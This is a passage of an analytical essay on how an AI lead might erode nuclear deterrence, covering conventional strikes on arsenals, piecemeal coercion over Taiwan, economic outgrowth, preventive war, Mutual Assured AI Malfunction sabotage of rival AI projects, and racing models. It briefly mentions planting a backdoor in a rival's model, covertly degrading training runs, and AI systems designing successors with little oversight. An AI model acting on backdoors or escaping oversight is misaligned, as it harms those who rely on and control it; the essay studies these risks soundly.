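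All 18 interviewees worked at American institutions, and one was OpenAI's own chief economist. Pruet and colleagues do not explain how the company chose them or what it asked. The paper is therefore better evidence of what worries American officials than of how Russia or China would react. None of the interviewees claimed to be able to predict the effects of AI, and Pruet and colleagues treat that uncertainty as a central finding.

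The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a 2026 study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, looked more directly at escalation. Participants in a Washington workshop imagined a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked responses by how escalatory they seemed. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons. They considered a nuclear explosion to burn out the drones' electronics highly escalatory, and politically unacceptable for NATO to use over its own territory.

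The Atlantic Council concluded that the target, the damage and the number of casualties determine how far a conflict escalates, and that the use of AI does not by itself make a nuclear response more likely. Participants in the off-the-record workshop considered a hypothetical attack, so their ranking shows what some specialists would recommend, not what leaders would do. NATO would also have non-nuclear ways to stop the drones. A state without such alternatives might be more willing to use a nuclear weapon, and an adversary does so in one of the study's less likely scenarios.

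Russia's nuclear threats would therefore be hard to believe if the leader's drones attacked a Russian base in Africa, but much easier to believe if the drones were destroying the army defending Moscow. The threats would become credible somewhere between these two cases, at a point that would probably depend more on how much territory Russia had lost than on how the leader had taken it.

### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

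A leader could also destroy a rival's nuclear weapons gradually with conventional weapons. In the 1980s the US Navy planned to sink Soviet missile submarines during the non-nuclear phase of a war, partly to shift the nuclear balance in America's favor. The political scientist Barry Posen warned that attacks on Soviet nuclear forces could cause escalation that neither side intended.

Destroying a rival's nuclear weapons slowly gives the rival time to decide whether to use them. If a campaign destroyed 5% of the remaining launchers each week, about 60% would be left after ten weeks, and reducing the force to 1% of its original size would take about 90 weeks. As the arsenal shrank, the rival's threat to use what was left would become easier to believe, because waiting would mean losing the ability to retaliate at all.

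Russia's restraint in June 2025 does not contradict this. Ukraine destroyed some Russian bombers, but Russia still had its silos, mobile launchers and submarines. North Korea has much less to spare. The Modern War Institute notes that South Korea already plans for conventional attacks on the North's nuclear forces, and asks how better AI for finding them would affect a crisis. Kim Jong Un might find even a few precise strikes intolerable if he thought more would follow.

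### Biological and other new weapons

AI might help a state develop biological or chemical weapons, or other ways to harm a country without defeating its army. Fearon worries less about states doing this than about individuals and small groups. States can deter one another, and a state that released an infectious disease would have to keep its own people from catching it. He also thinks it would be hard, even with AI, to design a disease that affected only one population, because human genes vary so much and immune systems are so complex.

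A threat of nuclear retaliation would be easy to believe once an attack had killed very large numbers of people. The victim would first have to decide who was responsible, which could be difficult. Scientists and governments still disagree about the origin of Covid-19, for example. The leading state might hope that similar uncertainty would help it avoid blame, but it could lose its cities if the rival retaliated without proof. An attack on power or water systems would create the same problem, although deaths might rise slowly enough for both sides to negotiate.

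New weapons could also help the weaker side. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that a desperate state could threaten to retaliate with an engineered disease or another weapon that nobody could contain. That would give it a deterrent even if the leader neutralised its nuclear forces, though it might not be able to protect its own people from the weapon.

### Political manipulation

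According to Mueller, advocates of AGI claim that its military value includes the ability to manipulate and "reprogram" a rival's political system. Fearon thinks it is fanciful that AI could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wants, and expects propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* tentatively predicts that superhuman persuasion would work very well on a person without AI assistance. It also suggests that leaders could protect themselves with their own AI advisers, which they would trust more and which would have the advantage of arguing for the truth. This defense would protect China better than Russia, which might have to rely on a foreign adviser that could be part of the manipulation.

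Nuclear weapons are of little use against manipulation. A government may not notice that it is being manipulated, and even if it does, it may be unable to prove who is responsible. Leaders who have been persuaded will not threaten to retaliate. Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons in response to large-scale internal subversion is therefore hard to believe, unless the subversion becomes an armed revolt with obvious foreign support. But there is little evidence that AI could control a hostile government's decisions about its own survival.

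### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a state could gain Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. But if output can buy more AI and robots, which then produce more output, a larger economy might grow faster. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

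$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is an economy's starting output, $t$ is time and $k$ sets how strongly growth feeds on itself. The table applies it to a leader with 60% of world output and a rival bloc with 40%. It assumes that they do not trade or share technology, and that their growth starts at 30% and 20% a year.

| Years | Leader's output | Rivals' output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
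| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 2 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 3 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 3.3 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output after three years and four months, so it could describe only part of a real boom. Forethought notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. The leader would need to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, but Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%.

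Forethought considers the spread of technology the most convincing objection. American AI companies would earn most by working with factories abroad, so many of the new robots would be in Germany or Japan, where others could copy them. A government could block sales abroad, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that copying would become harder once AIs did the research, because human spies could not join them. They think even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone else, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

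Forethought leaves military intervention out of its analysis, but a nuclear-armed rival could threaten to intervene, though it would struggle to decide when. It could hardly threaten nuclear war because American output had grown by 30%, especially if its own people were getting richer too. By the time the rival's relative decline looked dangerous, the leader might have built much better defences. A total embargo would be a clearer provocation and would match economic strangulation, one of Pakistan's thresholds for using nuclear weapons.

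North Korea has kept its independence despite its poverty. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, however, predicts that Russia's economic influence will dwindle, leaving the country with only its nuclear weapons, and suggests that it might then collapse politically as the Soviet Union did. That could happen, but a leader could not count on it, and whoever took over Russia would inherit the weapons.

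Growth would threaten nuclear deterrence more directly if the leader spent its new wealth on missile defence. In the last row of the table, the leader's economy is 51 times as large as its rivals' combined. If both sides spent the same share of output, the leader would spend $51 for every $1 its rivals spent. That would be enough if cheaper orbiting interceptors cost about $9 for every $1 of new enemy missiles, but not if they cost $86. A leader could therefore outgrow its rivals peacefully and later become able to stop their missiles.

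A country with a temporary lead could use resources in space to make it permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Forethought suggests that the leading country could claim much of the rest. Its rivals would lose nothing they already had, so they would again find it hard to justify a nuclear threat while it might still work.

### Coercion in small steps

A leader could combine these methods in steps, none of which seemed worth a nuclear war. In the auction model, a rival with 100 to lose would accept a 50% risk of nuclear war to resist a demand that would take 50 from it. If the leader split this into ten demands that each took 5, the rival would accept only a 5% risk to resist any one of them. But the leader would also gain less from each demand, so it should accept less risk too. Small steps therefore help the leader mainly when it can act first and leave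 its rival to decide whether to escalate.

A rival that sees the pattern and expects nine more demands may treat the first as if everything were at stake. The risk also accumulates. If each demand has an independent 3% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of war is 26% over ten demands and 46% over twenty.

Better planning could help the leader disguise the pattern. Pruet and colleagues describe traps that look attractive to anyone who doesn't think far enough ahead, and argue that an AI that plans further ahead than its opponent could set traps the opponent could not avoid. They also suggest that AI might infer the content of secret government discussions from other information. It might then estimate which demands a rival would accept. But *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that the decision to escalate can depend on domestic politics, fear for the regime's survival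 or a political leader's sense of honour. Political leaders may not know what they will do until the crisis comes, so there may be no decision yet for an AI to discover.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives an example in which the United States could gradually build overwhelming conventional superiority while using propaganda to convince the country's elite that China would suffer an embarrassing defeat in a war over Taiwan. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that a state with a large AI lead could interfere with its rivals' AI development and turn its lead into an economic and eventually military advantage. The table extends the Taiwan example into a possible sequence of events.

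| American action | What China would lose | Would China make a nuclear threat, and would it be credible? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply Taiwan with thousands of drones, mines and missiles | The ability to invade successfully | Unlikely, and hard to believe |
| Secretly disrupt Chinese industry and AI research | Growth and time to catch up | Unlikely without proof of who was responsible |
| Recognise Taiwan's independence and station troops there | A central national goal | Possible, but China would probably fight a conventional war first |
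| Defeat the Chinese attack and bomb bases on the mainland | Much of its armed forces, perhaps the Communist Party's hold on power | Likely, and dangerous to ignore |
| Demand that China give up its nuclear weapons | Its last protection against further demands | Almost certain, and credible |

The threshold would most likely come at the fourth step. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first makes earlier threats less believable, and a 2005 Chinese law calls for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, which makes a conventional war more likely. But some Chinese missile units can use either nuclear or conventional warheads, so American aircraft defending Taiwan might unintentionally destroy nuclear missiles. Chinese leaders could mistake this for the start of a disarming strike.

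If China backed down and the United States stopped after the third step, the United States would have changed Taiwan's status against the wishes of a nuclear power. It still could not occupy China, choose its government or take away its weapons. To go further, it would have to threaten things that China might accept a much higher risk of nuclear war to protect.

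## How rivals would respond to the prospect of an advantage

Rivals could act before the leading country is able to disarm them. If Chinese or Russian leaders thought American AI would make their nuclear weapons useless within three years, they would have three years to act, and some of their options would be dangerous even if that belief were wrong. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that peace depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do.

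### Danger before any advantage exists

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. The United States might build interceptors solely to stop North Korean missiles, but China cannot be sure of that and may build more missiles in response. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AI makes the dilemma worse because a rival can count missiles but cannot easily see what a data centre is training.

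A preventive war is one a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, while preemption means striking an enemy that seems about to attack. States are most tempted to fight early during a window of vulnerability, when one state has not finished protecting its forces and an enemy could still disarm it. The enemy has a reason to attack before the window closes, and the vulnerable state may want to act before its enemy is ready.

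A simple calculation shows how belief alone could cause a war. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability $q$ that its rival will gain a decisive advantage, which would cost it $X$. An attack has a chance $s$ of preventing this and costs $C$, including the risk of escalation. Attacking looks better than waiting when

$$qsX > C.$$

Suppose $X$ is 100 and $s$ is 50%. If the attack has a 5% chance of causing a nuclear war, which would also be a loss of 100, then $C$ is 5 and the state would attack if it put $q$ above 10%. Its decision depends on what it believes about the advantage, even if that belief is wrong.

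Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They argue that this may not happen with superintelligence, because policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction and an attack might not end the rival's programme. Citing a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war if the other's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

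### When the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme

American leaders faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when China was close to building a nuclear bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would help stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. American officials also considered air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

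A 1964 State Department study argued against attacking China's nuclear sites. It judged that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, and that the United States could not be sure it had found every important site. That September, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack.

They also had less time than they thought. In August, American intelligence had estimated that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year. China tested one on 16 October, using enriched uranium rather than the plutonium American analysts had expected.

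The United States decided against attacking China's nuclear program even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. Since then, Israel has bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but none of the countries they attacked had nuclear weapons. This record suggests that a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed state is unlikely. It is weaker evidence about whether a state would attack to stop a rival from building superintelligence. American officials could accept a Chinese bomb partly because they thought it would change little, and a government that expected to lose its independence to a rival's superintelligence would not have that reason for restraint.

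### What a rival would have to know

The table lists a rival's main options, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | What the rival has to know | When it has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Expand and disperse its arsenal | That its weapons might become vulnerable | Years before the leader's new weapons are ready |
| Raise alert levels | That an attack may be near | Hours or days before the attack |
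| Steal or copy the AI | Where the methods and model weights are | Before the leader tightens security |
| Negotiate limits | Whether the leader is keeping its promises | Before the leader is too far ahead to want a deal |
| Sabotage AI projects | Which systems matter and how to get into them | Months ahead, to prepare access |
| Attack data centres | Where the chips are, and whether losing them would stop the project | Before the AI has done the research the leader needs |
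| Threaten nuclear war | What the leader plans, and what it would give up to avoid war | Before the leader can disarm the rival or stop its missiles |

A rival can begin the milder responses on suspicion alone, but the more severe ones require detailed knowledge of secret projects. The rival may get that knowledge too late.

### More weapons and higher alert

If an attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher, a rival that doubles its launchers from 300 to 600 cuts the chance of losing them all from 74% to 55%. Dispersal and decoys make the attack harder still. But silos and submarines take years to build, so a rival that waited for proof of a breakthrough might not finish in time.

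China is already expanding its arsenal, and experts disagree about why. The political scientists Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan argue that China is responding mainly to American forces, which it fears could destroy or intercept its weapons. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment puts more weight on politics. He thinks Chinese leaders see a large arsenal as a symbol of strength that will make the United States accept China's rise. A third explanation is that China wants to discourage American nuclear threats during a war over Taiwan.

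These motives could all be at work. China's new silos only partly fit the first explanation. Satellites can see them, and mobile launchers are easier to hide, but an attacker would have to use many warheads on the silos. Fear of superintelligence probably did not start the build-up, because researchers found the new silo fields on satellite images in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But whatever the original motive, the extra launchers would help protect China against an AI-assisted first strike. Katzke and Futerman note that the build-up has also raised doubts about China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

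A state can disperse its submarines and launchers and prepare to launch on warning much faster than it can build weapons. But this higher alert level wears out crews and machines and makes mistakes more likely. The leading state may also see the preparations and conclude that its rival is about to attack.

### Copying the AI or agreeing to limits

A rival may prefer to catch up. Soviet spies obtained detailed plans of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, used a close copy. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that no technological advantage lasts long, because others copy it or find something better. That is a reasonable reading of past arms competition, but copying takes time, and a fast intelligence explosion might not leave rivals enough.

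Negotiation could spare both sides a race, but each would need to know whether the other was complying. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike, and inspections strict enough to tell them apart could expose industrial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to have recognisable features, such as distinct hardware. This might help limit AI in weapons, but it would not stop a civilian laboratory from building a superintelligence that could design weapons.

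Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They say a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked under those conditions before. But companies now train their most capable models to sell to ordinary customers, so the two may not be easy to tell apart in practice. Kreps suggests tracking computing power and energy use, which are easier to observe than software. Better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit based on these measures, because developers could do more with the same chips.

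A leader could also promise not to use its advantage. IAPS suggests that the United States could instruct its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block attempts to build a successor without that rule. China would have to trust that the instructions were real and that nobody could change them later. IAPS doubts that any promise made before the United States gained a decisive advantage would bind it afterwards.

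Mueller recommended in 2025 that the United States and China hold talks on reducing the risks of AI. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to start a dialogue, and the United States also announced a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The channel could help one government explain that an AI agent had broken into foreign computers by accident. Neither measure by itself gives either government the right to inspect the other's data centres, so a state that suspected a secret project would still depend on its spies.

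### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that states could deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that built and controlled a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and one that lost control of it could endanger everybody. Either prospect would give rivals a reason to stop the project, by secretly degrading its training runs or by destroying data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would dare to try for a strategic monopoly.

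Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has a similar name to mutual assured destruction, but it works mainly by denial rather than punishment. A nuclear power can punish an attacker even after losing its own cities, whereas under MAIM a rival has to break the AI project before it succeeds. If the rival acts too late, the leading state may already have the AI it needs to protect itself.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation is already emerging. To make it more stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. IAPS adds that a government that favoured MAIM might choose not to adopt the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor and sabotage its projects without using missiles. Weaker security would also make the AI easier to steal. Mueller points out that American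 companies own most of the data centres, and that it would be hard to make such a large and varied industry vulnerable on purpose.

IAPS breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives a rough probability for each:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60%).
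3. If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%, but raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. The second claim also requires an actual attack, so the result leaves out cases where deterrence succeeds and the United States holds back because of China's threat alone.

### Would a rival notice in time?

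MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the proposal assumes that rivals can monitor AI progress, recognise a dangerous level of it and intervene in time. Let $T$ be the time between the first clear sign of an intelligence explosion and the point at which sabotage comes too late. The rival can succeed only if

$$T > t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}.$$

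Suppose $T$ is six months. If the rival's spies need two months to confirm what is happening, its government needs one month to decide, and its hackers need four to get into the right computers, the attack comes a month too late. The rival could save most of those four months by hiding malware in the data centres years earlier. But the leader might find the malware and mistake it for preparation for war.

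Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could keep a large project secret, because China could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. IAPS agrees that China could probably follow American progress, but says predicting the consequences of a new technology is much harder than spying on it. It adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, their government might ignore what its spies report.

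Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney have also criticised the proposal. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford describes the proposal's parallel with nuclear deterrence and, as the title suggests, doubts that sabotage would deter rivals in the same way. AI Frontiers reports that Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis all think powerful states may lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival that is racing ahead. It replies that national security officials will understand the stakes, and that even allies would worry about a state that let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. This reply is stronger if the intelligence explosion is slow, because officials would have time to persuade their leaders.

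### Where would the red line be?

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI capabilities improve gradually. A rival might say it would attack once AI began to automate AI research, yet companies already use AI for some of that work. The leader could add computing power in small steps and never give its rival an obvious moment to act.

IAPS replies that a vague threat can still deter, as NATO's does when Russian aircraft approach its airspace. It adds that a rival could start with a small cyberattack to show it was serious, and leave time to negotiate before doing anything worse. The attack would work as a warning only if the leader realised who was responsible and why. Mueller notes that it is hard to deter a state that expects its sabotage to stay secret, although sabotage subtle enough to hide may also do less damage.

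### Would sabotage or an attack work?

An attack on data centres would not destroy copies of the AI stored elsewhere, and the leader could move its work underground or spread it among many sites. IAPS replies that computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places, and that protecting or dispersing it would take time during which China might catch up. China might also make the United States afraid to use an American model for military work by hiding a backdoor in it, or merely claiming to have done so. A six-month delay would remove most of the American lead over China, which Pimpale puts at seven months.

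An open attack would be much more dangerous than a cyberattack. Most Chinese missiles that can reach the American mainland carry nuclear warheads, so the United States might not know until impact whether a missile aimed at a data centre was nuclear. China could avoid this problem by smuggling in drones or explosives, but the attack would still be an act of war. IAPS notes that attacks on data centres would seem less extraordinary if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

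The United States could threaten to destroy Chinese data centres in return, but this might not deter China. In an earlier commentary, Mueller, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr compared the situation to chess, where a state losing the race may be glad to trade its rook for its opponent's queen. The United States would therefore have to threaten something China valued more, but that threat might be less credible and more likely to lead to a wider war.

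IAPS argues that Russia may have even more reason than China to stop an American project, because it cannot compete in AI. Russia could threaten nuclear war, and the threat might be credible if its leaders believed that the state's survival was at stake. But the United States might find it hard to believe that Russia would risk destruction over a training run. IAPS suggests that a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could damage the power grid and computers enough to set AI back by years. The evidence on the grid is mixed. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, concluded in 2019 that a single high-altitude explosion could cause a regional blackout but was unlikely to cause a long national one.

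### The "suicide region"

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a state can avoid disaster by not attacking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that a race to AGI is different because a state that holds back may suffer disaster anyway.

Tan compares the race with a nuclear first strike. If neither side attacks, both survive, and Tan gives this outcome a value of zero. A first strike costs $I$ to carry out and has a probability $\pi$ of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. If it fails, retaliation does damage $D$. The strike breaks even when the value of success, $V$, is

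$$V = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

Suppose a state would lose 1 unit of value by launching the strike and another 100 from retaliation if the strike failed, and the chance of success is 90%. The state should then attack only if success is worth more than $(1 + 0.1 \times 100)/0.9$, or about 12.2 units. If it would lose 200 units from retaliation, this threshold rises to about 23.3, so a more destructive response deters more strongly.

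For the AGI race, $\pi$ becomes the probability that the AI does what its owner wants, $V$ the value of winning, $I$ the cost of deploying the AI, and $D$ the loss from a global catastrophe if it goes wrong. The state that deploys first has an expected payoff of $\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$. A state that lets its rival deploy first gains nothing if the AI works and shares the catastrophe if it doesn't, so its expected payoff is $-(1-\pi)D$. The expected loss from catastrophe is equal in both cases, so deploying first is better whenever $V$ is greater than $I/\pi$, which is only about 1.1 with the same numbers.

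Tan calls the range in which winning is worth between 1.1 and 12.2 the suicide region. If winning is worth 5, a state expects to lose 6.5 by deploying first and 10 by letting its rival deploy first. It therefore deploys, although both states would be better off if neither did. Doubling the harm from the catastrophe raises the top of the region from 12.2 to 23.3 but leaves the bottom at 1.1, so a worse catastrophe does not discourage the race.

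The argument depends on Tan's assumption that the loser cannot launch a second strike because the winner dominates it in every domain. This assumption most needs proof, since AGI might leave Russia's submarines as hard to find as before. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the loser retaliates and does damage of 100 to the winner. Winning is then worth 20 less on average, and the value a state must place on victory to justify deploying first rises from 1.1 to 21.1. A state that valued victory at 5 would no longer deploy.

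A nuclear threat would not deter every kind of race, though. The loser would be much more likely to retaliate against attempted conquest than against the release of a new AI, so the leader could still deploy its AI and pursue smaller gains.

Tan also proposes closing the region with a penalty that falls only on the state that deploys an unsafe AI, or with an agreement to share the prize. In the original example, the winner would have to promise its rival about 48% of the prize. No court could force a state with a decisive advantage to accept the penalty or share the prize.

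### Is it rational to race?

Tan also assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys. Whether a state should race depends partly on whether that is true and partly on how good it would be to win alone. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), supporters of racing see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma. The table gives one state's payoff in each case, using the hypothetical numbers in the two papers.

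| View | Neither races | Both race | It races alone | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, whereas in the trust dilemma it should race only if it expects its rival to race. With these numbers, a state in the trust dilemma should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too. The disagreement is mainly about whether winning alone would be better than having no race, which depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI or provoke a war.

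Supporters of racing to build AGI believe that it is possible soon, that controlling it would give a decisive advantage, that it matters greatly who gets it, and that rivals are racing or soon will be. They add that AGI would bring large benefits, such as cures for diseases, and that researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing increases the risk of accidents and war, and may persuade a rival to race that otherwise would not. It is also uncertain whether rivals are racing or soon will be. Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China did not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence.

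Katzke and Futerman argue that a race for decisive advantage is self-defeating. If China can steal American research, it will keep up, and if it can't, it may attack. Tighter security might even make an attack easier, by concentrating the project in fewer places. They consider three reasons China might not attack, and think none of them justifies racing. If China does not understand what superintelligence could do, the United States has no reason to race against it. The project is probably too big to hide. And if China holds off because it expects to win, the race must be so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety.

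They leave out the possibility that China might be unable to steal enough to keep up, yet unwilling to attack a nuclear power. Burdette and Demelash's doubts about preventive attack make this outcome plausible, and the American decision not to attack China's nuclear program in 1964 gives it some support. A supporter of racing could therefore accept that China might attack and still think the risk worth taking. But that risk would be greatest if the United States were right that superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage, because China would then have the strongest reason to attack.

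Kreps thinks reaching AGI sooner could make war less likely. She argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments must guess what their rivals can do, and that shortening this period would leave fewer chances for mistakes. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate crises and see how an opponent might interpret their actions. Mueller is less optimistic, because decisions to go to war depend on many factors and an AI would have few past cases to learn from.

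Miles Brundage, in another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners. AI companies once held some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks to test new ones. Kreps's argument also assumes that governments can see roughly how advanced their rivals are. A fast, secret race would give them less time to find out. A fast, open race would require each state to reveal how much computing power its largest projects used, which would also help a saboteur choose targets.
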